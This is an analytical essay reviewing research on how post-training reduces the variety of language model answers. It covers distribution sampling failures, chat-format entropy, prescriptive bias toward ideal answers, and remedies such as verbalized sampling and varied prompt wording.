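Making a Think model answer without reasoning hardly changed the variety of its answers on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning block at the start of each response to test whether the model gives similar answers because it always reasons its way to the same conclusion. The mean distance was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without it on GSM8K, and 0.091 and 0.102 on PRISM. Accuracy changed much more, falling by 18% on GSM8K and by 32% on the programming benchmark HumanEval.

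The likely reason is that SFT trained the final answers along with the reasoning. The narrower distribution is stored in the weights, and the model uses the same weights whether or not it reasons first.

Karouzos and colleagues go further and say that suppressing reasoning recovers no variety on any task. Their own figures for summaries don't fit that claim:

| Summaries of | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
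|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| XSum articles | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

Without reasoning, summaries became about twice as varied, and for Reddit posts the model regained most of the base model's variety. But the summaries also became much worse, and on the CNN and Daily Mail articles the judge preferred them to reference summaries 48% less often. The extra variety may therefore come largely from differences among bad summaries. The model had also never trained on empty reasoning blocks, so a model built to answer directly might behave differently.

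### Removed errors and lost alternatives

When a base model solves only half its problems, some of the variety in its answers comes from mistakes, which training is meant to remove. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the mean distance among all responses and among only the correct ones. For example, if the first distance falls by 0.10 after training and the second by 0.06, they count 60% of the loss as genuine narrowing and the rest as removed errors.

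| Task | Share of the loss found among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable rules) | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety came from programs that didn't work, while on IFEval most of it came from responses that had followed the instructions. Narrowing can therefore serve as quality control on some tasks and be harmful on others.

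The division is approximate. A prompt counts only if a model answered it correctly at least twice, so a weaker model's figure comes disproportionately from easier prompts. Sentence embeddings are also a crude way to compare programs, because two programs that solve a problem by quite different methods can still have similar embeddings. The division is impossible for stories and opinions, because no program can mark them as correct.

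Narrowing also affects majority voting, which samples many answers and keeps the most common one. With 16 samples per problem, voting raised GSM8K accuracy by 24% for the base model and 22–26% for the RL-Zero models, but by 0.4% for Think. Most of that difference arose because Think already got 93% right and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison uses two models that both got about 49% on a set of algebra problems. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics gained 15% from voting, while the Think model without reasoning, which had half as much variety among its correct answers, gained 7%.

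How much voting helps depends on whether a model repeats its mistakes. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time. The first always gives the same answer to a given problem and is right on 60% of problems, so voting doesn't help it. The second is right in 60% of its attempts at every problem and makes a different mistake each time it fails, so voting makes it right almost every time. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that variety among correct answers determines how much voting helps, but that variety can't be the direct cause, because two correct solutions by different methods count as the same vote. Varied correct solutions are probably a sign that a model's mistakes vary too.

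Voting lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, it lowered the accuracy of every model.

### Tests with a known target

A task with stated probabilities shows how far a model's answers are from the distribution they should follow, whereas embedding distances show only that the answers have become more alike. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee first asked GPT-4o for random choices, 200 times for each kind. It chose 42 in 78% of requests for an integer from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of requests for an integer from 1 to 10. Its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. When they forbade 42, the model's preference shifted to 37, which appeared in 52% of calls.

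Other instructions gave explicit proportions, such as 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o never gave a forbidden number, but it gave the same permitted number in all 200 calls. It followed the ban, which applies to each answer separately, but not the even split, which can only be met over several answers.

Jang and colleagues measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the model's two most likely options. When they asked for A or B without stating proportions, the gap was 6.5 nats, or odds of about 665 to 1. When they asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, the gap grew to 14.75 nats, or odds of about 2.5 million to 1. With proportions stated, the gaps ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 nats across the target proportions. The model seems to treat the larger proportion as a hint about which answer is correct.

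GPT-4o's base model isn't public, so Jang and colleagues compared smaller open models before and after post-training. They used five targets: a fair coin, an even choice from 1 to 5, a 70/30 split and two uneven choices among five options. They averaged each model's total variation distance from these targets. A model that always gave the most likely option would score 0.54.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
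|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The post-trained Qwen model collapsed completely on every target. The base models weren't reliable samplers either, and all failed on both uneven five-way choices. Llama was an exception on the 70/30 split, which post-training brought closer to its target. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so a model can lose much of its variety without preference training.

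OLMo 2, an earlier family than Olmo 3, has a public model from each training stage. The TV distance of its 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. SFT and DPO each account for a little over 40% of the rise. But when Yang and colleagues measured the same model's branching factor on stories, SFT had about twice the effect of DPO. The ranking of stages therefore depends on the task and measure, even within one model.

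The base models in these comparisons got three worked examples in the prompt, while the post-trained models got a chat-formatted request without examples, so some of the difference could come from the prompts.

### Adding the update in small amounts

Jang and colleagues removed this weakness with an experiment on the weights themselves. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version, which gives the total update, τ. They then built models with weights

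θ = θ_base + ατ

and gave all of them the same prompt with three examples. At α = 0 this is the base model, at α = 1 it is the released model, and at α = 1.25 it goes a quarter further in the same direction. The lower half of the table gives the average probability of each model's favourite answer.

| Measure | α = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV distance, OLMo 2 (base to SFT) | 0.236 | 0.254 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
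| TV distance, Qwen2.5 (base to post-trained) | 0.198 | 0.291 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Favourite's probability, OLMo 2 | 0.395 | 0.431 | 0.477 | 0.550 |
| Favourite's probability, Qwen2.5 | 0.588 | 0.635 | 0.849 | 0.947 |

The answers become more concentrated as the update grows, even though the prompt stays the same. This is good evidence that the weights cause most of the narrowing. But the intermediate models never existed during training, so the table doesn't show the path training took.

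The experiment also gives a rough idea of the chat format's effect, which was noticeable for Qwen and almost absent for OLMo 2. The released Qwen model had a TV distance of 0.540 with its usual chat format, compared with 0.459 in this experiment. For OLMo 2 after SFT, the figures were 0.321 and 0.317.

Jang and colleagues tested whether any large amount of extra training could cause this loss. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, which starts from the same base model and continues pretraining on trillions of tokens, mostly without instructions. Its TV distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, so the loss depends on the kind of training, not just the amount. The experiments don't separate the effects of each post-training method, because every OLMo 2 stage builds on the one before.

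### The disagreement about reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning slightly raised variety in the Olmo 3 Think line, lowered it in the Instruct line and moved OLMo 2 further from its targets. These results differ partly because the measures differ, since a model can write more varied summaries and still answer "heads" every time it is asked to flip a coin.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think line gained variety because its reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, which let the model return to answers that SFT and DPO had suppressed. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Instruct line had no penalty either and lost variety. They also suggest, more convincingly, that the Think model was already so narrow that it could hardly get narrower, while the Instruct model still had variety to lose. On GSM8K, the Instruct model entered reinforcement learning with a distance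 of 0.141, and this stage removed 37% of the base model's variety.

Results on reasoning problems are more discouraging. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* tracks the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. During SFT, single-attempt accuracy improved, but the chance of success over many attempts fell quickly, and reinforcement learning did not restore it. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, an early stage-by-stage study, found that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of token predictions and of finished outputs differently.

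In both Olmo families, reinforcement learning had a small average effect compared with SFT and DPO combined. That may not hold for models trained with much more computing power for reinforcement learning.

### Low entropy depends on the chat format

A post-trained model's certainty about the next token depends on the kind of text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the next-token entropy of the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B. The median was 0.02 nats on its own chat responses, equivalent to choosing among 1.02 equally likely tokens, and 1.74 nats, or 5.7 tokens, on ordinary web text without chat markers.

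The chat responses differed from the web pages in format, author and style. To separate format from authorship, G. and Lindsey collected responses from five models to the same 20 prompts. They gave Llama each response as the assistant's turn in a conversation, as the user's turn and as plain text. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own responses in all three formats, and it dropped further when the text was in the assistant's turn. For the base version of Llama, entropy on the same texts showed almost no difference between authors and only a modest difference between formats.

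When G. and Lindsey repeated the test with five post-trained models, each had its lowest entropy on its own text. The difference was about 0.1–0.4 nats in models of around 70 billion parameters and roughly zero in models of around 2 billion. Authorship therefore explains little of the 1.72-nat gap between chat and web text, most of which must come from the format and the kind of text.

Post-training usually trains a model only on the assistant's turns in a conversation, which would explain why the format matters so much. The special tokens that open the assistant's turn appear before every example response, so they become a cue for the narrow distribution. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the advantage for its own text appeared after SFT, but only in the assistant's turn. DPO extended it to the user's turn and to plain text, and reinforcement learning widened it a little.

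G. and Lindsey also tested how a single token changes the entropy of the next prediction. They took a context with entropy H, added a token with surprise S and measured the new entropy H′. The results roughly followed

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + b

The first term describes how entropy responds to surprise, falling when a token is unusually predictable and rising when it is unusually surprising. The slope a was similar inside and outside the chat format. The constant b was near zero for web text but strongly negative in chat, so entropy fell there even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected. A chat response therefore tends to become more predictable from the start. But the chat measurements all came from the first token of a response, while the web measurements came from running text. The first word of an answer often determines what kind of answer follows, so position could explain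 some of the difference.

A median of 0.02 nats still leaves room for different responses, because a few uncertain tokens can decide what a response is about. But sampled responses suggest that post-trained models settle on a topic early. G. and Lindsey gave Llama eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 responses to each. For every request, the post-trained version covered fewer topics than the base version and repeated its most common topic more often. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the structural tokens of chat templates also make responses to open-ended prompts more alike, even at high temperatures.

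Anyone measuring narrowing therefore has to use prompts that resemble users' conversations. A test on web text could make a very narrow chat model look almost as varied as its base model.

### A stylistic study that found no difference

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, concludes that post-training doesn't cause the recognisable style of AI text, which seems to contradict all of this. Mahapatra counted 24 features of style, such as headings, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in text from 13 models, and divided each feature's frequency by its frequency in a large collection of mostly human-written text. A ratio of 1 means that the feature is equally common in both. Across four pairs of base and post-trained models, the ratios showed no statistically significant difference.

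In the terms used for opinions and random numbers, the study's ratios describe the centre of a model's style, not the spread of its answers. A model that put a heading on every essay would have an extreme ratio even if it wrote a hundred different essays. Another model could return the same human-sounding paragraph every time and score close to 1.

Even for style, the finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that nothing changed. The average ratio rose by 138%, 174% and 1,194% in three pairs and fell by 14% in the fourth, with p-values from 0.26 to 0.89. The test couldn't distinguish even the largest rise from chance because a few rare features dominate the averages. In the OLMo pair, the post-trained model used headings about 2,100 times as often as the human text did, and this one feature accounts for more than four-fifths of the model's average.

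All 15 prompts asked for formal discussions of subjects such as remote work and climate change, but Mahapatra compared the results with a mixture of every kind of document. People, too, use more headings in reports than in novels or forum posts. Mahapatra names this difference in context as a main cause of the extreme ratios.

An average ratio close to 1 also evidently doesn't require good writing, partly because overused and underused features can cancel out. To try to restore variety, Mahapatra trained small models with a bonus for high entropy. The one with the largest bonus came much closer to an average ratio of 1 than three commercial models did, but its perplexity rose from 48 to 787, so it had become far worse at predicting text. The same small model without any bonus also scored much better than the commercial models.

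The study does support the narrower claim that some habits people associate with chat assistants already appear in base models when the prompt asks for an essay. The highest ratio for "delve into", about 178, came from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training may therefore strengthen a style that pretraining and the prompt have already made likely. This is compatible with the large losses of variety in repeated answers.

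## The shift from the typical answer toward the ideal one

Training can move the centre of a model's answers as well as reduce their spread, and one theory predicts that the centre moves toward an ideal. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) propose that a sampled answer has a descriptive part, which reflects what is common, and a prescriptive part, which reflects what the model represents as ideal. Suppose people watch 3.5 hours of television a day on average, and 2 hours would be better for them. If someone asks a model how much television a person watches a day, the theory predicts an answer below 3.5 hours.

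This prescriptive pull is different from typicality bias, which favours text that was already likely and so leaves the most likely answer in place.

### What comes to people's minds

The first version of the paper, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), took the idea from psychology. People can't consider every possible action before they choose one, so only a few come to mind. In *What comes to mind?* (2020), Bear, Bensinger and colleagues tested whether an option's value affects whether people think of it. They showed 1,200 participants 100 amounts of time spent on "flubbing", an invented activity, each with a health grade. Long times got the best grades in some groups, short times in others, and times near 50 minutes in the rest. Participants then gave the first number of minutes that came to mind.

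When long or short times had the best grades, these numbers differed clearly from the participants' own estimates of the average, in the direction of the better grades. When middling times had the best grades, there was no significant difference. The formula that fitted best was

P(x) ∝ f(x) exp(v(x))

where f(x) is how common the amount x is and v(x) is its value. An amount that is half as common as another is equally likely to come to mind if its value is higher by ln 2, or 0.69.

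Apart from the scale factor β, this formula is the same as the one for the target of reward training, with frequency in place of the reference model's probability and value in place of reward. The resemblance makes a shift toward the ideal answer plausible in models trained on human ratings, but it is no reason to expect one in base models.

### Measuring the shift

The method uses three questions, each asked in a separate conversation. One asks for the average (A), one for the ideal (I) and one for a sample (S), such as "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?" The shift is

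α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so α is positive whenever the sample lies on the ideal side of the average. Dividing α by the distance between the average and the ideal gives a normalised shift, α̂ = α / |A − I|. This is 0 when the sample equals the average, 1 when it equals the ideal and above 1 when it lies beyond the ideal.

In the first version of the paper, GPT-4 at a temperature of zero gave an average of 3.5 hours of television, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 2.5. The shift is (3.5 − 2.5) × (+1) = 1 hour, and the normalised shift is 1/1.5 = 0.67, so the sample was two-thirds of the way from the average to the ideal. This example is better as an illustration than as a finding, because a table in the April 2025 revision lists the same average and ideal at temperature zero but a sample of 3.5, which makes the shift zero.

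The normalised shift becomes meaningless when the average and the ideal nearly coincide. For car washes per year, GPT-4's estimate of the average was 12.02, its ideal was 12.00, and its sample was 3.34, which gives a normalised shift of 8.68/0.02 = 434. The main tests therefore count only how often α is positive. Because A is the model's own estimate of the average, a positive α doesn't mean the sample is further from reality than A is.

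### An invented hobby

For real activities, nobody knows exactly what a model has learned about the average or the ideal. Sivaprasad and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a hobby called "glubbing" and supplying both in the prompt. Each prompt listed 100 people's glubbing hours, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45, and a grade from A+ to D− for each person. High numbers got the best grades in one condition and low numbers in another. In the control condition of the later version, numbers near the middle got the best grades. The model then had to pick a number to represent glubbing hours.

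The table gives the mean of 100 answers per condition, with the standard deviation in brackets. When asked for the average instead, every model gave about 45 in every condition.

| Model | Low numbers ideal | Middle ideal | High numbers ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (temperature 0) | 36.0 (2.0) | 44.4 (2.0) | 46.6 (2.0) |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.3 (4.1) | 44.9 (6.1) | 46.6 (4.7) |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.4 (17.2) | 44.5 (16.3) | 46.7 (4.6) |
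| Llama 2 7B | 36.8 (18.2) | 44.5 (18.4) | 46.1 (24.6) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.9 (6.1) | 43.8 (8.1) | 54.2 (4.9) |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1 (5.4) | 44.2 (5.6) | 54.0 (4.8) |

The first three models moved in the predicted direction both when high numbers were better and when low numbers were better, and the control answers stayed close to the average. Llama 2 7B moved clearly only toward the low ideal. Mistral and Mixtral moved strongly toward the high ideal but slightly in the wrong direction when low numbers were better. Mixtral's difference in the wrong direction was statistically significant, so the paper's "significant" label for that condition does not support the theory.

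One weakness is that the grades weren't the only cue. The prompt for the high ideal also included doctors' advice to glub as much as possible, and the prompt for the low ideal included a warning of serious health risks. A model could take the request as a question about how much someone *should* glub. To check whether the wording mattered, Sivaprasad and colleagues tried ten versions of the request, including one that told the model to make its number follow the distribution. Answers were still 1.3 to 5.9 hours below the reported average with a low ideal and 1.5 to 2.8 hours above it with a high one. A further instruction not to go lower (or higher) than likely values didn't remove the shift either.

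They also raised the supplied mean in steps from 45 to 545. The answers rose with it, and were always above the mean when the ideal was high and below it when the ideal was low. At a mean of 245, for instance, the answers averaged 261 with a high ideal and 241 with a low one.

I think this is the best evidence for the theory, though it only shows that models respond to an ideal the prompt has just described.

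 It doesn't establish that they bring ideals of their own to ordinary questions.

### Ordinary questions and the number three

The first version of the paper tested GPT-4 on real activities, using 40 concepts from the human research, 36 of which gave usable results. GPT-4 was asked for the first number that came to mind for quantities such as sugary drinks in a week or lies told in a week. Its answer was on the ideal side of the average in 24 of the 36 cases, and 24 or more would happen by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.033).

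However, many of the answers make no sense. GPT-4 gave 3.7 calories a day and 3.6 phone checks a day, while people who answered the same questions gave averages of 1,859 calories and 17 phone checks. For the share of students who cheat on an exam, GPT-4 gave 3.35%, although it had put the average at 67.3%. Of its 36 answers, 25 were between 2.4 and 3.8. At a temperature of zero, it answered exactly 3 for 30 of the 40 concepts, and all its answers were from 2 to 4.

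A default answer of about 3 could produce the whole result. Most of the concepts are things people want less of, with averages well above 3 and ideals at or near zero, so a small number usually falls on the ideal side of the average. On the same table, a program that always answered 3 would score 26 out of 36, slightly better than GPT-4, with a p-value of about 0.006, even though its answers don't depend on any ideal. GPT-4's answers moved from the average toward 3 for 34 of the 36 concepts, but toward the ideal for only 24.

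Concepts with an ideal above the average help separate the two explanations. GPT-4's results included six such concepts, and its answer moved toward the ideal for only two, coffee and laundry. Both had averages below 3, so a default of 3 would also produce those moves. For exercise, sleep, carbohydrates, and fruit and vegetables, the answer fell, moving away from the ideal. In the human data, answers moved toward the higher ideal for six of seven such concepts.

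The request for a first number probably caused much of this, since it invites a favourite number. Models are unreliable samplers of numbers in any case, as Renda, Hopkins and Carbin found in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*

### The test with 500 concepts

The April 2025 revision expanded the test to 500 concepts in ten areas, including health, education, technology and travel. It also dropped the request for a first number and asked, for example, how many hours of television a person watches in a day. GPT-4 answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.8. Sivaprasad and colleagues excluded failed prompts and concepts whose average and ideal were identical, which left 444 concepts. The sample was on the ideal side of the average for 304 of them, or 68%, far more than chance would produce.

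They repeated the test on other models. Their own summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), counts 15 models, while the table of results in the revision lists 14. Five pairs allow a comparison of base and post-trained versions:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.8% | 71.6% |
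| Llama 3 70B | 72.6% | 77.7% |

The share was higher after post-training in every pair, and it rose with size within each family. All the base models except the smallest were significantly above 50%. Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the shift toward the ideal seems to start in pretraining and that RLHF makes it stronger. The claim about pretraining is plausible, because people write a great deal about how things ought to be, and a base model learns from that text. The claim about RLHF is less secure, because these pairs show the combined effect of all post-training, not of RLHF alone, and the differences of 3 to 11 percentage points are small for samples of a few hundred concepts. Size isn't the only influence, since GPT-4 scored lower than the post-trained Llama 3 8B.

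The percentages also measure only the share of concepts on which a model's answer moved toward the ideal, not how far it moved. A model that moved a hundredth of the way to the ideal on every concept would score 100%, so a rising percentage doesn't show that the shift gets larger.

The larger test does not rule out a default number, though its new wording makes one less likely, because a plain question gives the model less reason to answer 3 for everything. The revision reports only the total of 304, without comparing it with the score of a fixed small number or separating ideals above the average from those below it. Its appendices also repeat the old table and the answers at temperature zero as support for the theory. The objection invalidates the 36-concept result and is weaker but unresolved for the 500 concepts.

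The old table also affects the comparison with people. Sivaprasad and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) between GPT-4's normalised shifts and people's, and concluded that the model's ideals differ from people's. If most of GPT-4's answers were a default number, the correlation would be close to zero whatever its ideals were.

The only later repetition is a small personal project, *Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling* (2026), which used plain questions and GPT-4o mini. The sample moved toward the ideal for 11 of 25 concepts. Several others showed no shift because the model gave the same number for the average, the ideal and the sample. When the project gave the model graded data on invented activities and told it to ignore the grades, the mean normalised shift was −0.007. This is too little evidence to overturn a result from 444 concepts, but it suggests that the shift doesn't occur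 in every model or with every set of questions.

### When the common answer is below the average

A model could also show this shift because it gives the most common number, even if neither an ideal nor a favourite number influences its answers. Suppose nine out of ten drivers get no parking tickets in a year and the tenth gets ten. The average is one ticket, but the most common number is zero, which is also the ideal. A model that always gives the most common number would answer zero, and its normalised shift would be 1.

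For many undesirable things, most people are below the average and a few are far above it. Narrowing could then look like a prescriptive pull, because a model that settles on the most common value moves away from the average and often toward the ideal. This would also fit the higher shares after post-training.

Neither this explanation nor a default number accounts for the glubbing results, where the supplied values were roughly symmetrical and a high ideal raised the answers. Comparing each sample for the 500 concepts with the model's estimate of the median or most common value would be a useful check. Separating the concepts by the direction of the ideal would also help, as it did for the smaller set.

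Sivaprasad and colleagues have some evidence that doesn't depend on quantities. They gave GPT-4 six descriptions for each of eight concepts, such as a dog, a hospital and a high-school teacher. It rated how average and how ideal each description was, and how good an example it was of its kind. In 39 of 46 cases, the example rating differed from the average rating in the direction of the ideal one. However, one of the three questions behind the example rating asked whether the description was a "good example", and the word "good" invites a judgement of quality.

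### Recovery times

In the medical test, the model played a doctor and gave a recovery time in weeks for a patient with four listed symptoms. It later gave its own average and ideal recovery times for the same symptoms. The ideal was shorter than the average for 30 of 35 symptom lists, and the time it gave as a doctor fell on the ideal side of the average for 26 (p = 0.003). Sivaprasad and colleagues warn that such a shift could lead to patients being discharged too early.

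Most of the shifts toward the ideal were small. Of the 34 lists with published details, 25 show such a shift, and in 16 of those it was half a week or less. For three lists, the average was 12.5 weeks, the ideal was 12 and the sample was 12 or 12.1. A preference for whole numbers could produce these shifts, yet each counts as a move of 80–100% of the way to the ideal. A few shifts were larger, such as a fall from 4.5 to 2.5 weeks for a list that began with painful urination.

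Rounding down can't explain everything, because the sample rose in all four cases where the ideal was longer than the average, in one case from 2.5 to 3.4 weeks. The direction of the ideal therefore seems to matter here, which supports the theory better than the early 36-concept table does.

The test is weak evidence about safety in hospitals, however, because it compares the model's answers with its own estimates, not with records of real patients. Some lists also describe lasting conditions that have no ordinary recovery time. Thirst, frequent urination, fatigue and blurred vision are classic signs of diabetes, and for that list the sample was 12 weeks, *longer* than the average of 9.5.

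### A moved centre can keep its spread

All these tests measure where the answers are centred. The 500-concept test averaged ten answers to each question and compared the averages, so its result would be the same whether the ten answers were identical or far apart.

The formula from the human research shows that a shift need not reduce variety. Suppose the numbers that commonly occur follow a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 10. If value rises steadily with the number, as v(x) = 0.05x, multiplying the curve by exp(v(x)) moves the mean to 50 and leaves the standard deviation at 10. If value instead peaks at an ideal of 65, as v(x) = −(x − 65)²/600, the mean also moves to 50, but the standard deviation falls to 8.7. α is the same in both cases.

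In the glubbing results, the mean shifted both with and without a loss of spread. With a low ideal, Llama 3 70B's mean answer fell to 35.4, but its standard deviation was 17.2, close to the control's 16.3. With a high ideal, the mean shifted less, rising to 46.7, but the standard deviation fell to 4.6.

Some models also gave narrowly spread answers in the control condition. The control answers of GPT-3.5, Mistral and Mixtral had standard deviations between 5.6 and 8.1, compared with about 14 for the 100 values printed for the high-ideal prompt. But middling numbers got the best grades in the control, which could have drawn the answers together. The request for a number to "represent" glubbing hours is also a reason to stay near the middle, so a model that does so isn't necessarily failing to sample.

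To show that an ideal reduces variety, an experiment would need a control prompt that asks for a random person's hours without mentioning grades or health advice. It could then add an ideal to the prompt and compare the whole distribution of answers, using the standard deviation or the entropy as well as the mean. Running the same prompts on a base model and its post-trained version, at the same temperature, would show whether post-training moves the centre, reduces the spread or does both.

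## Ways to restore variety and what they show about the cause

Ways to restore variety also help show how it was lost. If a different prompt brings missing answers back, training didn't erase them and only made them unlikely as responses to the original prompt. If an answer returns only after changes to the weights, the loss isn't limited to how the model responds to one prompt.

### Asking for several answers at once

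The easiest remedy, called verbalized sampling, is to ask for five responses in one request, each with a probability, instead of asking for one response five times. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends a prompt that instructs the model to sample either from the full distribution or only from its tails, meaning answers with a stated probability below 0.10.

The explanation is that a collapsed model gives its most probable response to any request. That response is a single joke if the user asks for a joke about coffee, but a list of five jokes if the user asks for five. The paper argues that when the user also asks for probabilities, the most probable response comes close to the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

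The researchers collected 30 responses per prompt from commercial and open models. The table compares asking for one response, asking for a list of five, and asking for a list of five with probabilities. The first three rows give the mean embedding distance as a percentage, and the last three give human ratings of pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Measure | One at a time | List | List with probabilities |
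|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, distance | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, distance | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, distance | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* reports a 1.6 to 2.1 times gain in variety, measured by distance, when a creative writing prompt asks for a list of answers with probabilities instead of a single answer. A plain list without probabilities already achieves 59–89% of that gain. The human ratings give more support for including probabilities, because raters saw almost no difference in variety between stories from single requests and stories from plain lists.

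Other evidence suggests that the probabilities add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured coverage, the share of valid answers to a simple question that a model gives when allowed up to 100. When a plain request for all answers also asked for probabilities, coverage rose from 92.4% to 93.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but fell from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o. With the instructions in the system prompt instead, asking for probabilities raised coverage from 83.0% to 89.3% for Llama and from 76.3% to 77.6% for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, the placement of the instructions therefore affected coverage more than the probabilities did.

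A higher score also doesn't mean the model has become less predictable. Suppose it writes the same list of five different jokes in all six calls, so every user sees the same list. Of the 435 pairs among the 30 jokes, only 75 match, so the mean distance is still 83% of the distance between two different jokes.

A test of the Tulu 3 models at each training stage gives more evidence about the cause. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4. When the prompt asked for a single poem, the score was 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed near 30 at every stage. DPO therefore roughly halved the variety of single answers but hardly affected the lists produced by verbalized sampling, so the loss at that stage depends largely on the form of the request. No prompt in the test restored the base model's full variety, though some of that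 variety may have been bad writing.

The researchers designed the method around typicality bias, but the method's success is weak evidence that this bias causes narrowing. Single answers had already lost more than half their variety before preference training began, and asking for a list would increase variety no matter what had made the single answers alike.

With verbalized sampling, someone who wants one story has to wait and pay for five. Quality fell somewhat with both kinds of list, mostly in smaller models, and very long lists lowered it further. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones, and the quality of their answers improved when the prompt also asked them to reason first.

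The probabilities a model states may also be wrong for the task. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the averages over ten runs were close to how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text (a KL divergence of 0.12). This is good evidence that the model can still express frequencies it learned in pretraining. But someone who wants a random state needs each one to have a 2% probability, and text frequencies favour California. Asking only for unlikely answers raises measured diversity further, but by design it makes rare answers too common.

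### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

A model can state a distribution correctly and still be unable to sample from it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five tasks with known proportions and tried ten prompts on each. Eight prompts asked for one answer per call. Some of these also warned the model about its bias, gave worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. All eight had an average total variation distance from the target of between 0.43 and 0.52. The other two asked for the whole distribution in one call, either as a list of examples or as probabilities, and both averaged 0.03.

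Giving the model a sampling algorithm didn't help, because the model has to supply the random number the algorithm needs. For example, a model could pick a number from 1 to 100 and answer A if it is 70 or below, but if it nearly always picks 42, it will nearly always answer A.

The 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because the model only had to repeat the "A 70% of the time" it had just read. Jang and colleagues ran a more demanding test, using survey questions whose answers weren't in the prompt. They took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from the opinion polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used. In the usual method, the model answers each question as 100 invented respondents, each with a stated race, sex, age, education, income and party, and the experimenter pools the answers. The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real results. When the model instead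 estimated the population's distribution in one call, the average distance was 0.22.

The usual method fails partly because each invented respondent's answers vary so little. When the experimenters asked 100 combinations of respondent and question 50 times each, 57% gave the same answer every time. Using the profiles of real people who had answered each question didn't help, and the distance was 0.48. Description also beat pooled answers on subjects the model knew less well. On the 25 questions it described worst, the distance was 0.34 for description and 0.49 for pooled answers.

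Even so, 0.22 means more than a fifth of the probability is on the wrong answers. Pew publishes its poll results, so the model may have been partly recalling them. Jang and colleagues warn that description may be less accurate for populations outside the training data.

Studies in other areas found a similar gap. *CogGym* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with human responses in psychology experiments. On text experiments, the median divergence from the human responses was 0.29 when the model answered ten times and 0.11 when it described the distribution. Even a perfect sampler would diverge somewhat with only ten answers, but description also did better in 91% of those experiments. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), models that nearly always named the same travel destination when asked for one gave 34 or 35 destinations when asked for a distribution. Those distributions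 had an entropy of 4.0 to 4.2 bits, equivalent to 16 to 19 equally likely destinations. However, the first request is for the model's own pick, while the second is for an estimate of how often each place would come up.

These results show that post-training leaves much of a model's information about alternative answers intact. They don't show that this information is an unchanged copy of the base model's output distribution, because a model can also describe opinions using what people have written about surveys.

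### Varying the wording of the question

Some uses need a separate answer from each simulated person, so a single description is not enough. For these, Jang and colleagues kept the 100 calls per question but randomly varied three features of the prompt: the order of the answer options (four versions), the wording of the question (three) and the position of the respondent's description (three). This gives 36 combinations without adding any calls. The average distance from the real results fell from 0.46 to 0.36.

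The method works because each version of a prompt has its own output distribution. Suppose 25 of the 36 versions always produce "agree" and the other 11 always produce "disagree". The pooled answers will be about 69% "agree", although no single version produces any variety. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect on entropy, so the change has to affect the model's choice. On open-ended questions, which have no options to reorder, rewording alone raised entropy by an average of 0.98 nats in four smaller models.

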